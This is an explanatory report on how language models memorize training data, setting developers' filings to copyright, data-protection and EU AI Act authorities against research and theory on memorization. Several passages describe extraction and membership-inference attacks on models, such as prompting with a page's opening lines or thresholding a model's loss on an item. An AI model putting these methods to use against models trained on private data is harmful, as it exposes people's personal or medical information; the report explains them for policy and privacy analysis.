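# Claims that breadth and scale make foundation models safer: what developers told regulators and what the evidence shows

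## How a model can learn general patterns and still retain specific text

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains on very broad data, such as much of the public web, and that people can adapt to many uses. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their training data usually include copyrighted books, news articles and pages about private individuals, so several kinds of public authority have had to ask how much of that material a finished model keeps.

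Developers have often argued from generality instead of measuring a given risk, saying it must be low because the model is broad or large. A common form of this argument is the dilution claim, which holds that each item is so small a part of the training data that the model retains almost nothing of it. A regulator deciding when to accept such arguments without a test needs some knowledge of how training works, because a single procedure produces both the model's general skill and any text it stores.

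### Training on the next token

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains weights with a toy model that predicts a company's sales from its advertising. The model might start with a poor guess, such as sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000. Training compares its predictions with past figures and changes the two weights, perhaps to 50 and 7,500, to improve the fit. A language model has billions of weights, which start out random.

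Text enters the model as tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026), an introductory university text, uses "unhappiness" to illustrate why it is more practical to build rarer words from parts than to keep an enormous vocabulary with an entry for every possible English word.

During training, the model predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The Copyright Office's example is a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". After "There are few", the adjustment makes "people" more probable. Another book in the data may begin a sentence with "There are few sights", and training on that passage makes "sights"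 more probable. Each adjustment serves only to make one particular text more probable, but after a vast number of them the weights reflect what many passages have in common, including grammar, facts and styles of writing.

To produce text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate sampling step picks one. The program adds that token to the prompt and repeats the process. After "once upon a", a model might assign a probability of 95 percent to "time" and a small probability to "midnight", which follows those words in Poe's "The Raven". Because each token is sampled, the same prompt can lead to different outputs.

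Researchers found that when they trained larger models on more data with more computing power, a single model could handle many tasks that had previously needed special training. Early examples answered analogy questions from the SAT, the US college entrance test, and translated English into French on instruction alone. Developers also mix sources to make their training data broader. The Pile, a public training set, combines 22 collections, including nearly five million biomedical articles and a set of full-length books. A model trained on a broad mix can still see the same pages repeatedly, because some developers draw on favored sources, such as Wikipedia, more often than on others.

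### A phone number on a single web page

Suppose a piano tuner in Chicago puts her phone number on her web page, the number appears nowhere else, and a developer trains a model on data that includes the page. Several things could then be true of the model, and people often confuse them.

A model overfits when it does markedly better on training data than on new data of the same kind. Developers check for this by comparing the model's average error on the two. The piano tuner's number hardly affects that comparison, because ten digits make up one part in a hundred billion of a training set of a trillion tokens. A model could therefore reproduce the number perfectly and still show no measurable overfitting.

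The model might instead have memorized the number. A model has memorized a training item when its weights store enough information about that item to make it unusually probable as output. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay written for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) define memorization as occurring when someone could recover, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a piece of training data. On this account, memorization happens during training, and the item is in the model whether or not anyone asks for it. They offer Google Books as an imperfect comparison. Google holds complete scans but shows searchers only snippets, and it permanently withholds some pages.

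Extraction is getting the model to output a memorized item exactly or nearly exactly. For example, someone might type in the opening lines of the piano tuner's page and get her phone number in the model's continuation. Regurgitation is the output of a memorized item whether or not the user sought it, as when a user asks for a sample business card and receives the piano tuner's real number. Either event shows that the model memorized the number. The absence of both is much weaker evidence that it didn't, since a developer can filter phone numbers out of the model's output without changing its weights.

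A model's output is evidence of memorization only if it contains something that the prompt did not. If a user types a number and asks the chatbot to repeat it, a correct answer doesn't show that the model had memorized the number, because it would repeat an invented one equally well.

In another kind of attack, membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular item was in the training data. The U.S. standards agency NIST (2025) describes a simple method. Training reduces a model's error on the items it trains on, so the attacker measures the error on the item in question and guesses that it was in the data if the error is below some threshold. An attacker who tests the piano tuner's page already has the page and learns only that the developer used it, which does the tuner little harm. The harm is greater in NIST's own example, a model trained on a study of patients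 with a rare disease, because a person's presence in the data reveals the diagnosis.

None of these tests can easily show that a model has not memorized a text or was not trained on it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that failure to extract a text is not evidence that the text was absent from training. Models do not memorize everything they train on, and a given prompting method does not reach everything they have memorized.

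### The probability of a whole passage

"Unusually probable" has a precise meaning. The probability that a model outputs a given passage after a given prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed from the prompt and the tokens already produced:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

Since every factor is at most 1, the product shrinks quickly as the passage grows. The table gives the product for a 50-token passage, a common length in tests.

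| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Average attempts for one exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.6 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.9 | about 0.005 | about 190 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 10^15 | about 10^15 |

A model that gives each correct next token in a passage a probability of one half is predicting well, but it would almost never reproduce the passage exactly. An exact copy is likely only if nearly every token is close to certain. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), when a model is this certain about a passage from its training text, it has almost always memorized the passage. Very short or formulaic passages are harder to judge, because a capable model can predict some of them without having seen them.

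"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense. The Copyright Office cites researchers who tried it on Meta's Llama 3 model. Given "Colorless", the model assigned "green" a probability of 20 percent and each later word a probability of more than 90 percent. Multiplied together, these give the rest of the sentence a probability above 14 percent. Because the sentence makes no sense, its meaning can't explain that probability. The model had probably learned the sentence itself, which is famous.

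### From abstract patterns to specific ones

Developers commonly say that their models learn statistical patterns, not texts. Cooper and Grimmelmann agree that models learn patterns but deny that this rules out copies. The patterns, they write, can be "highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between." A model can learn that every frame of a certain video format is 3,840 pixels wide without copying anyone's expression. It can also learn that "widely" comes before "regarded" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, and if it learns enough patterns this specific, it has memorized the book.

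The piano tuner's phone number illustrates the same range numerically, if the model handles each digit as one token. A model that has learned only that phone numbers have ten digits gives each digit a probability of about one in ten, so her full number has a probability of about one in ten billion. If the model has also learned that Chicago numbers often begin with 312, as hers does, the first three digits are nearly certain and the probability rises to about one in ten million. This is still a general pattern, found on thousands of pages. A model that gives each of her digits a probability of 0.99 has learned her specific number, and gives the whole number a probability of about 0.9. All three models would write a plausible number on request, and a user who saw only the output could not tell which of them had copied a real one.

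Training does not limit a model to learning general patterns. The U.S. Copyright Office drew on Cooper and Grimmelmann's account and added that, while the goal may be to learn abstract patterns, the process does not appear to be restricted to any one level of abstraction.

The account also counts against the opposite view, that everything a model produces is a collage of stored pieces. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the counterexample of generated images that show Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. No such picture existed for the model to copy, so it must have combined things it had learned separately. They contrast this with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced a slightly grainy version of one photograph from its training data when given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz".

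Some critics dispute that a model must contain a copy of the text it reproduces. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over reproduced articles, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick infringes too, since anyone who measures its length precisely enough and decodes the digits can find any article there. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that all the information in the toothpick example comes from the person who chooses the measurement. In the newspaper's examples, the prompt held the start of an article and the model supplied text that the prompt did not contain. The legal scholar Oren Bracha makes a more serious argument, that training takes only "meta-information" from works, which copyright does not protect. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that if the wording were not in the model, its appearance in the output would be an extremely improbable coincidence. This seems right, but it does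 not settle Bracha's second argument, that some memorization may be unavoidable if a model is to learn the unprotected patterns at all. That argument depends on technical questions that remain in dispute.

A developer cannot get a list of the texts a model has memorized by inspecting its weights. Image files in a folder are indexed and stored separately, but one weight in a neural network may contribute to many patterns, and one memorized passage may be spread over many weights. The developer can only test the model with particular texts or reason about what it probably contains.

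### What depends on the answer

It matters a great deal to copyright authorities and courts whether the copy is in the model or only in an occasional output. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues explain that a model which has memorized all or much of a book may itself be an infringing copy under US law, and that courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. The developer could still argue fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Copyright law also applies to specific works, whereas most technical studies report an average over the training data, which can be near zero even if a model has stored a few books in full.

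Patent offices deal with this question less directly, but the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office advises the federal government on intellectual property policy in general, so developers also have reason to give it their views on training data.

A data protection authority may have to decide whether the piano tuner can have her number erased. EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, but if the model's weights hold the number, deleting the web page and the training file will not remove it from the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that a line of research tries to remove particular items from trained models, which would make little sense if models stored none.

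Health authorities have to consider the privacy of patients' records, and the rare-disease case shows that a model can do harm without outputting any of them. Overfitting is also a concern in itself, because a diagnostic model that does well only on the patients in its training data may fail on new patients.

In all these fields, memorization is riskier when a developer publishes the weights. Every copy of the model then contains whatever the original memorized, and the developer cannot enforce its output filters on those copies.

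Regulators can accept some reassurances that rest on reasoning. Differential privacy, a way of training with a mathematical guarantee, limits how much any one item can change the trained model, whether or not anyone attempts extraction. NIST still recommends practical audits alongside the theory. An argument from breadth provides no comparable limit for any particular text, and even informed people can badly misjudge how much of a text a model has memorized. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who helped test how much of various books open-weight models had memorized, told the newsletter Understanding AI that the team had expected to be able to reproduce "one or two percent" (*Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, 2025). The 42 percent was for one model and one book, and most of the models tested had not memorized most of the books.

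## What developers told regulators

Between 2019 and 2025, AI developers, investors and trade associations made five claims to authorities in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They said that each work a model is trained on contributes very little to it, that a well-built model does not overfit and so does not copy, that a model contains no copies of its training data, that memorization is rare, and that a general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself.

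The earliest of these filings is OpenAI's *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence*. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office had asked on October 30, 2019, whether existing law, including fair use, adequately addressed AI systems that learn from large volumes of copyrighted material. OpenAI replied that training is fair use and asked for the question to be settled authoritatively because legal uncertainty was costly for developers.

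The U.S. Copyright Office opened its own inquiry in August 2023. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Stability AI all filed comments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023). Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, also filed (a16z, 2023). Two years later the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to the patent office and the White House on the same subject (BSA, 2025).

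Developers discussed data protection in a consultation by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, which summarized the responses without naming the developers (ICO, 2024). In the EU, developers and industry groups commented on the draft AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. OpenAI sent officials a white paper in September 2022, and BSA led a joint statement by ten industry associations the same month (BSA, 2022).

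| Date | Filer | Addressee | What the filer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After October 2019 | OpenAI | U.S. Patent and Trademark Office | An authoritative decision that training is fair use |
| September 2022 | OpenAI | EU Commission and Council officials | An exemption from high-risk duties for providers that exclude high-risk uses and address misuse |
| September 2022 | BSA and other associations | EU institutions | No coverage of general-purpose AI in the AI Act |
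| Late 2023 | Google, Meta, OpenAI, a16z | U.S. Copyright Office | Treatment of training as fair use, without new licensing rules |
| 2024 | Developers, unnamed | ICO | Acceptance that training cannot do without data scraped from the web |
| May 2025 | BSA | U.S. Patent and Trademark Office and the White House science office | Access to large data sets, with training as fair use |

The copyright filings are mainly legal arguments, and OpenAI, a16z and BSA did not ask either office to waive a technical test. But the legal argument relies on factual claims. If a model keeps nothing of a work, training looks like gathering statistics about it, which copyright does not forbid. An authority that accepts the legal conclusion for this reason also accepts the factual claims, usually without measuring anything.

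Only some of the claims are arguments from generality. If an argument works just as well for a model trained on a single novel, it does not depend on breadth or scale.

### Each work contributes very little

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its main language model in 2019, on more than eight million documents. In its comment to the patent office, OpenAI argued that useful patterns emerge only from an enormous number of works, so each one "contributes very little to the overall AI system." In a footnote, OpenAI added that losing one work from the training data would do little harm to the model's quality, but losing all the copyrighted works would do a great deal.

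Used as a reassurance about memorization, the dilution claim has three premises:

1. A model learns patterns that appear only across a very large number of works.
2. Each work therefore contributes very little to the model as a whole.
3. A work that contributes very little to the model leaves almost nothing of itself in the model.

The conclusion is that the model retains almost nothing of any one work. OpenAI stated the first two premises. The third needs evidence, because what a work contributes to a model is different from what it leaves in the model. In OpenAI's footnote, a work's contribution is its effect on the model's quality. If a developer removed the Chicago piano tuner's web page from the training data, scores on tests of general ability would not detectably change, whether or not the model had memorized her phone number.

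This argument does rely on generality. It doesn't apply to the model trained on one novel, because that novel is all of its training data. It is also weaker for a work that appears many times in the training data, such as a famous speech, because the work then makes up more of the data than the count of distinct works suggests.

In 2025 BSA went further and claimed that "the more data available for training, the less risk there is" of infringement. It quoted two lawyers in support, though neither quotation included experimental results. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, called memorization an edge case "at the moment." Sy Damle, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, warned that models trained on smaller sets of licensed or public-domain material would be more likely to regurgitate it.

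Researchers can test BSA's claim by training otherwise identical models on different amounts of data, as long as each model sees its data the same number of times. A developer with less data may repeat it more often, and the repetition, rather than the size of the data set, could then cause a higher rate of copying.

They would also have to decide whether "less risk" means less risk for each work or for the developer. Suppose a developer enlarges a training set from a million works to a billion, and the share of works the model memorizes falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Each work is then a tenth as likely to be memorized, but the number of memorized works rises from 10,000 to a million, so the developer is more likely to face a claim. BSA wrote of the risk of "any possible infringement," which sounds like the developer's risk, but the dilution argument supports at most a lower risk for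 each work.

Some developers also told the ICO that large and varied data sets help models avoid bias and inaccuracy. This argument may be better than the one about memorization, since bias and inaccuracy often depend on how a model behaves across many cases. Evidence for it would not apply to memorization, where a single item can cause harm.

### Copying as overfitting

OpenAI's second argument in 2019 was that "well-constructed" systems "generally do not regenerate" unaltered, nontrivial parts of any work they trained on. It gave the example of MuseNet, its music generator, which had trained on thousands of music files and which OpenAI said could imitate a genre or an artist without copying part of any song. It also wrote that nobody could read a specific web page from the training data by studying the system or its outputs.

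In footnote 53, OpenAI explained that a system that regenerated a work would be an example of "undesirable *overfitting*," which it described as a failure to learn the underlying patterns. It compared an overfit language model to a program that has memorized its data without learning the language. Given the beginning of a sentence, the program can repeat any sentence it has heard that starts that way, but it cannot produce a new one.

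The argument's premises are that a model has overfit if it reproduces a training work, and that a well-constructed model does not overfit. If both are true, a well-constructed model does not reproduce training works.

The first premise is the one that needs evidence. The program in the footnote can only repeat text, so it clearly has not learned the language. A large language model might write new sentences fluently and still repeat some old ones, a case the footnote omits. Such a model could pass the usual test for overfitting, which measures only average error, and still reproduce a particular article word for word.

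The phrase "well-constructed" can also make the claim untestable. If reproducing a work is enough to show that a model was not well constructed, the claim is true by definition, and a regulator learns nothing from it about any actual model. BSA's 2025 reference to a "well-designed AI model" has the same problem. A regulator could check the claim if the developer said in advance what makes a model well constructed, such as deduplicated training data, and then tested whether models built that way copy less.

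On its own, this argument rests on a model's quality, not its breadth. It becomes an argument from generality when a filer attributes that quality to the size of the data, as BSA did when it claimed that a well-designed model with a sufficiently large data set "should never (or only in the rarest of circumstances)" produce output substantially similar to a specific work.

In its footnote, OpenAI also pointed to differential privacy as work that tries to make outputs "provably" distinct from all inputs. That description is loose, because the guarantee limits only the influence of any single item, so a model trained this way could still output a phrase that appears in thousands of documents. Differential privacy is still the only reassurance in the comment with a mathematical basis. OpenAI did not say it had used it to train GPT-2 or MuseNet.

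### No copy in the model

Developers made their most categorical claims in 2023. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model itself, whether text, images or other formats. OpenAI called the contrary view "a common and unfortunate misperception of the technology" and described weights as large strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships among tokens. a16z wrote that models are "not vast warehouses of copyrighted material." Meta told the office that models learn patterns and relationships and do not store copyrighted data, according to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*. In the UK, some developers told the ICO that their models do not "store" personal data.

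OpenAI's version is the easiest to set out as an argument:

1. A model's weights are numbers that record statistical relationships among tokens.
2. Numbers that record statistical relationships are not copies of a text.

On this argument, the model contains no copies. Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is doubtful, because a statistical relationship can be as specific as the order of the words in a particular paragraph. The Copyright Office noted that AI researchers have long written about language models' ability to "implicitly store and retrieve knowledge."

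The argument does not depend on breadth. A model trained on a single novel would also consist of numbers that record relationships among tokens, even if it could recite the whole novel. Filers often placed this claim beside the dilution claim, but regulators should assess the two separately. Weights could still hold a copy of a work even if large data sets dilute individual works, and a ruling that weights can hold copies would not show that they usually do.

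OpenAI illustrated its view with pictures of cups. As The Decoder summarizes the example, a model that sees many images labeled "cup" learns which visual features make something a cup, much as a child does, and can then draw a cup that no one has drawn before. This is a fair account of how a model learns a common concept, but a poor guide to how it handles an item without many similar examples to average over, such as the piano tuner's number.

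One version of the claim does rely on scale. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told the Copyright Office that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while its training set holds around 80,000 gigabytes of images. The group argued that no amount of compression would let the model contain all that information. This is convincing, because the weights are one twenty-thousandth the size of the data. But the weights still have plenty of room for copies of a small fraction of the images, and comparing sizes doesn't show which ones.

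Google's sentence is ambiguous for a similar reason. "The training data" can mean the whole data set, which would make the sentence almost certainly true of any large model. It can also mean any item in the data set, which would make the sentence conflict with what OpenAI told the same office. In reply comments, OpenAI acknowledged that a language model can "on rare occasions" memorize training data and output a verbatim excerpt when someone prompts it with another part of the same text. A model can do this and still contain no copy of the text only if "copy" means something narrower than stored information from which the model can produce the text.

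Several filers added that training is not meant to store works. a16z wrote that training algorithms are designed to extract facts and statistical patterns, and OpenAI called memorization "a bug, not a feature." Many developers told the ICO that they did not intend to process personal data and that any processing was purely incidental. The ICO listed this among the misconceptions it wanted to correct. A developer's purpose can matter in law, particularly under fair use, but it is not evidence of what a model has memorized, because training adjusts the weights toward every text in the data, including those the developer had no interest in.

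### A rate of about one percent

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Meta cited a study that had found a memorization rate of approximately one percent for one language model. a16z cited the same study as evidence that even "sophisticated attacks" on models had shown "extremely small rates of memorization," and its footnote gave the rate as roughly one percent for models trained on deduplicated data. The Copyright Office, however, read the study as finding that a model called GPT-J had memorized *at least* one percent of the Pile, a training set with more than 200 million documents. That figure is a minimum for one model, not a typical rate, and the office added that even one percent may not be trivial at that scale.

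The rarity claim starts from a test, so it is not an argument from generality. But it shows that the models and works before the authority carry little risk only if the tested model and text resemble them, and that resemblance needs its own evidence. A newer model may be larger, its developer may have repeated some sources more often, and a famous novel is not a typical document. Applying the average to a particular book without testing that book is again reasoning from generality.

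The filers also described different quantities. The one percent figure is a share of training text, while a16z was describing a share of outputs when it wrote that output is not substantially similar to any particular work "the overwhelming majority of the time." These shares can differ. If a chatbot has memorized a whole cookbook but only one user in a million asks for a recipe from it, almost all of the chatbot's outputs are original, but the cookbook's author still has reason to object. OpenAI wrote "on rare occasions" without giving a number or specifying either quantity.

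### Concessions and changes in wording

In its 2019 comment, OpenAI conceded that a system might generate output that infringes an existing work. It thought a well-constructed system was unlikely to do this by accident, "though it remains possible due to overfitting or developers' intentions." It proposed letting copyright owners sue over the output, as they would over a human's work. OpenAI said it was addressing only whether training infringes copyright and largely leaving outputs aside.

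Later filers made similar concessions. Google told the Copyright Office in 2023 that substantially similar output was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out, according to The Decoder. In 2025 BSA acknowledged that people could use AI to create infringing material and called for full and effective remedies when they do. It also said that some developers limit which prompts a system accepts. After these concessions, the dispute is about how often copying happens and whose work is copied, which general reasoning is poorly suited to answer.

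OpenAI's explanation of copying changed between its two US copyright filings. In 2019 it described copying as a sign that a model had failed to learn. In 2023 it accepted that language models trained on large amounts of text sometimes memorize parts of it, and said that developers take steps to prevent this and to block verbatim output when it occurs. The newer account is easier for a regulator to work with, because an outsider can ask what the steps are and test whether they succeed.

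BSA's wording in 2025 was closer to the older account, but stronger. OpenAI had written that well-constructed systems "generally" do not copy, while BSA wrote that they should never do so, or only in the rarest of circumstances. BSA also described the amount of data as a protection in itself. This is not evidence of a change across the industry, because Google, Meta and Anthropic are not among BSA's listed members, and OpenAI and Google sent the White House their own comments in March 2025. The letter also does not show how developers now put the claim to British or European authorities.

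### A general tool is not high-risk by itself

The fifth claim is about a model's uses, not its training data, and goes back to how the European Commission first defined risk. In a 2020 policy paper, the Commission proposed to judge whether an AI application was high-risk by both its sector and its intended use, according to *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023). A system for screening job applicants fits this scheme easily, but a language model that can summarize, translate and answer questions has no single sector or intended use.

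In 2022 the French presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, and members of the European Parliament proposed changes to the draft AI Act that could have brought foundation models under the rules for high-risk systems. OpenAI responded in its white paper that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but acknowledged that GPT-3, its language model at the time, has capabilities that people could put to high-risk uses. OpenAI also objected to a proposal to classify systems as high-risk if they generate text that readers could mistake for a human's. It feared that the wording would cover GPT-3 and its image generator, DALL·E, merely because they could in theory produce such output, and it preferred a requirement to tell people when content is artificial.

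The argument is that a system is high-risk because of its sector and intended use, and a general-purpose model has no particular sector or intended use, so the model is not high-risk. This is a sound reading of the Commission's original test, but it does not show that the model is low-risk. BSA and the other associations described general-purpose AI that way when they complained of "virtually impossible" obligations on "low-risk AI." That description is justified only if serious risks come from particular uses, not from the model itself.

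Memorization is a reason to doubt this premise. If a model has memorized the piano tuner's number, a cooking assistant and a hiring tool built on that model both contain it, even though only hiring is a high-risk field. The breadth of the model's uses does not reduce the problem and may spread it.

Besides breadth, OpenAI cited its use policies, reviews of new customers and monitoring for abuse. It said it would not support an application that used GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support one that suggested text for job postings, for a person to check before publication. OpenAI explained that these controls depended on offering GPT-3 through its own online service. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot supervise users in this way, so the argument is weaker for open-weight models.

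In the white paper, OpenAI also raised a practical objection that does not depend on GPT-3 being safe. The French draft exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. OpenAI argued that this could reward providers for not looking into misuse. It proposed to exempt those that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. Providers would then have had to do some assessment to qualify, although the white paper did not propose an outside check on the results.

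Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). The US government took a related view in an informal paper of October 2022, which Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes. The government warned that suppliers may have limited knowledge of how customers use their systems and so could not always carry out the required risk management. This limited knowledge may be a good reason to divide responsibilities, but it is not evidence of low risk. A supplier that cannot see how people use its model also cannot easily assure a regulator that those uses are safe. It is well placed to test for memorization, however, because that requires access to the model and its training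 data but not knowledge of its customers.

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article, made OpenAI's white paper public in June 2023. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* reports that OpenAI told TIME it had provided the paper at the request of EU policymakers and that the draft had evolved substantially since then. The version of the AI Act that EU legislators approved in 2023 did not describe general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and set a more limited set of requirements for foundation models. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* credits the company with this result, but it is hard to tell how much was due to OpenAI because Microsoft, Google, the US government and the trade associations had all pressed for lighter duties on general-purpose providers.

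That autumn, about fifteen of the associations, including BSA, were still urging the negotiators to focus on high-risk uses and not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

EU legislators accepted part of the argument in the final Act. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI* explains that general-purpose models do not count as high-risk, because their range of potential uses is so wide. But their providers have separate duties, including a policy for complying with EU copyright law during training. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, describe a narrower category for models with high-impact capabilities. A model can pose a systemic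 risk partly because of its reach, so the Act treats wide use as a reason for more scrutiny of the most capable models.

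## What theory says about size, overfitting and memorization

OpenAI's overfitting argument assumes that a model that does not overfit does not copy. The dilution claim assumes that a model retains almost nothing of a work that contributes very little to it. Both assumptions are about training in general, so researchers can test them mathematically without examining any particular model, and neither is true in general. Theory does support one argument from scale, because differential privacy reduces a model's accuracy less as the training data grow.

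### An average can hide a complete copy

The usual check for overfitting relies on average error and can miss far more memorized text than a single phone number. The error on each token is called its loss, and theorists often express it in bits. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the token a probability of one half, 2 bits if the probability was one quarter, and close to 0 if the model was nearly certain of the token.

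Suppose a model trained on a trillion tokens has an average loss of 2 bits per token on new text. It has memorized 1,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each, so its loss on them is almost zero, but it predicts the rest of its training data no better than new text. The novels make up one ten-thousandth of the training data, so memorizing them lowers the average training loss only from 2 bits to 1.9998. No developer would call a gap that small overfitting, even though the model could recite all 1,000 novels.

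Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made the relation exact for classifiers, which are models that assign labels to items such as photographs. Vitaly Feldman, then a researcher at Google, measured how far a model has memorized the label of one training item as a difference between two probabilities:

memorization = P(correct label after training with the item) − P(correct label after training without it)

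The average of this quantity over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. A gap of 1 percentage point could therefore mean that the model has memorized every label very slightly, or 1 percent of them completely and the rest not at all.

A large gap is more informative because it shows that a model has memorized much of its data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) drew this distinction two years before OpenAI's comment, concluding that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible but is not necessary for it. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about memorization in large language models, which occurs even after large-scale deduplication.

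Memorization can also begin early in training. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) placed a random sequence in a model's training data. After one pass through the data, the model was already eight times as likely to produce that sequence as another random one in the same format.

### Why accuracy can require memorizing rare cases

Feldman proved that for some kinds of data, better training cannot remove memorization without making the model less accurate.

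A hypothetical model learns to name insects from 10,000 photographs. Common species account for 89 percent of all insect photographs, and the training set includes many photographs of each. The other 11 percent show uncommon or very rare species, and the model cannot learn the name of one species from photographs of another.

| | Uncommon species | Very rare species |
|---|---|---|
| Number of species | 1,000 | 100,000 |
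| Share of all photographs, for each species | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Species with exactly one training photograph | about 368 | about 100 |
| Accuracy gained on new photographs by memorizing those species' names | about 3.7 percentage points | about 0.001 percentage points |

The training set contains about 468 species with one photograph each. Memorizing the names of the uncommon ones helps because new photographs of them will keep appearing, while memorizing the names of the 100 very rare ones will almost never help. One photograph is not enough to determine how rare a species is, so the training algorithm can gain the 3.7 points only by memorizing all 468 names.

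Feldman's theorem puts a price on each singleton, meaning an example that is the only one of its kind in the data:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

The price, τ₁, is the expected frequency of a kind of item that has turned up exactly once in n examples. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind and E denotes an average over kinds, then

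τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

For the insects, τ₁ is about 0.79/n. Feldman also worked out a case closer to real data, a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17 percent of the examples are singletons, and each one the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error. If there are ten equally common labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15 percent, and a model that does not memorize singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

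This is a counterexample to the premise behind the dilution claim. Each singleton photograph of an insect adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the model's accuracy. That is a very small contribution by the measure in OpenAI's footnote, yet the most accurate model memorizes the photograph's label completely.

Feldman's theorem assumes that the algorithm does not know in advance how frequent any particular kind is, and that it cannot work out many of the labels from other examples. If hardly any kinds have a frequency near 1/n, a model can avoid memorizing singletons with almost no loss of accuracy. Collecting more photographs of the same kinds of insects moves a developer toward that case, but extending the collection to new regions adds new singletons, so breadth alone does not remove the need to memorize.

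Experiments in image recognition support the theory. Feldman reports that he and Chiyuan Zhang later identified memorized examples in several standard image collections, and that models trained without those examples were significantly less accurate. Visual inspection showed that the memorized examples were a mixture of outliers, mislabeled images and correctly labeled but unusual ones, which also matched the theory.

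### Storing details that turn out not to matter

Few people would object to a model storing a label such as an insect's name, which contains little information. Language models raise a further concern because they can store whole passages, including details irrelevant to prediction. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) proved that for some tasks an accurate model must store such details too.

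One of their tasks is like identifying which clinic a medical form came from. The form has 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Each clinic answers certain questions the same way on every form, out of habit, while the other answers depend on the patient. If the training data include only one form from a clinic, the model can't tell the clinic's habits from the patient's details. A new form from that clinic will match the old one on all the habitual answers and about half of the others, so the best strategy is to keep essentially the whole form for comparison, including the patient's details. If the data include a hundred forms from the clinic, the model can identify its habits and discard everything else.

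Brown and colleagues expressed the result as a quantity of information. For n examples of d bits each, they proved that any algorithm with close to the lowest achievable error produces a model M that satisfies

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

The left side is the information the model holds about the particular data set X, beyond what follows from P, the general pattern behind the data. The right side means this amount is at least a fixed fraction of all the bits in the data. They proved a stronger version for predicting the next symbol in a sequence, a simplified form of what language models do. In that version, the model must contain nearly all the information in a large subset of its training examples.

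These results lend some support to Oren Bracha's argument that a model may be unable to learn unprotected patterns without some memorization, but they do not establish it for actual language models. The proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language. An English speaker who reads one page by an unfamiliar author already knows which features are ordinary English, and a language model can likewise learn those features from other texts. Brown and colleagues expect weaker results to hold without independence, as long as the algorithm cannot tell useful details from useless ones. A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, says it is unclear how far such findings extend to more typical data sets.

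The proofs also apply only to algorithms that come close to the lowest achievable error, and nobody knows how close a commercial language model comes. They do not show that an attacker could extract the stored information efficiently. Brown and colleagues recovered singleton examples from small classifiers they had trained on artificial data, but left attacks on other systems to later work.

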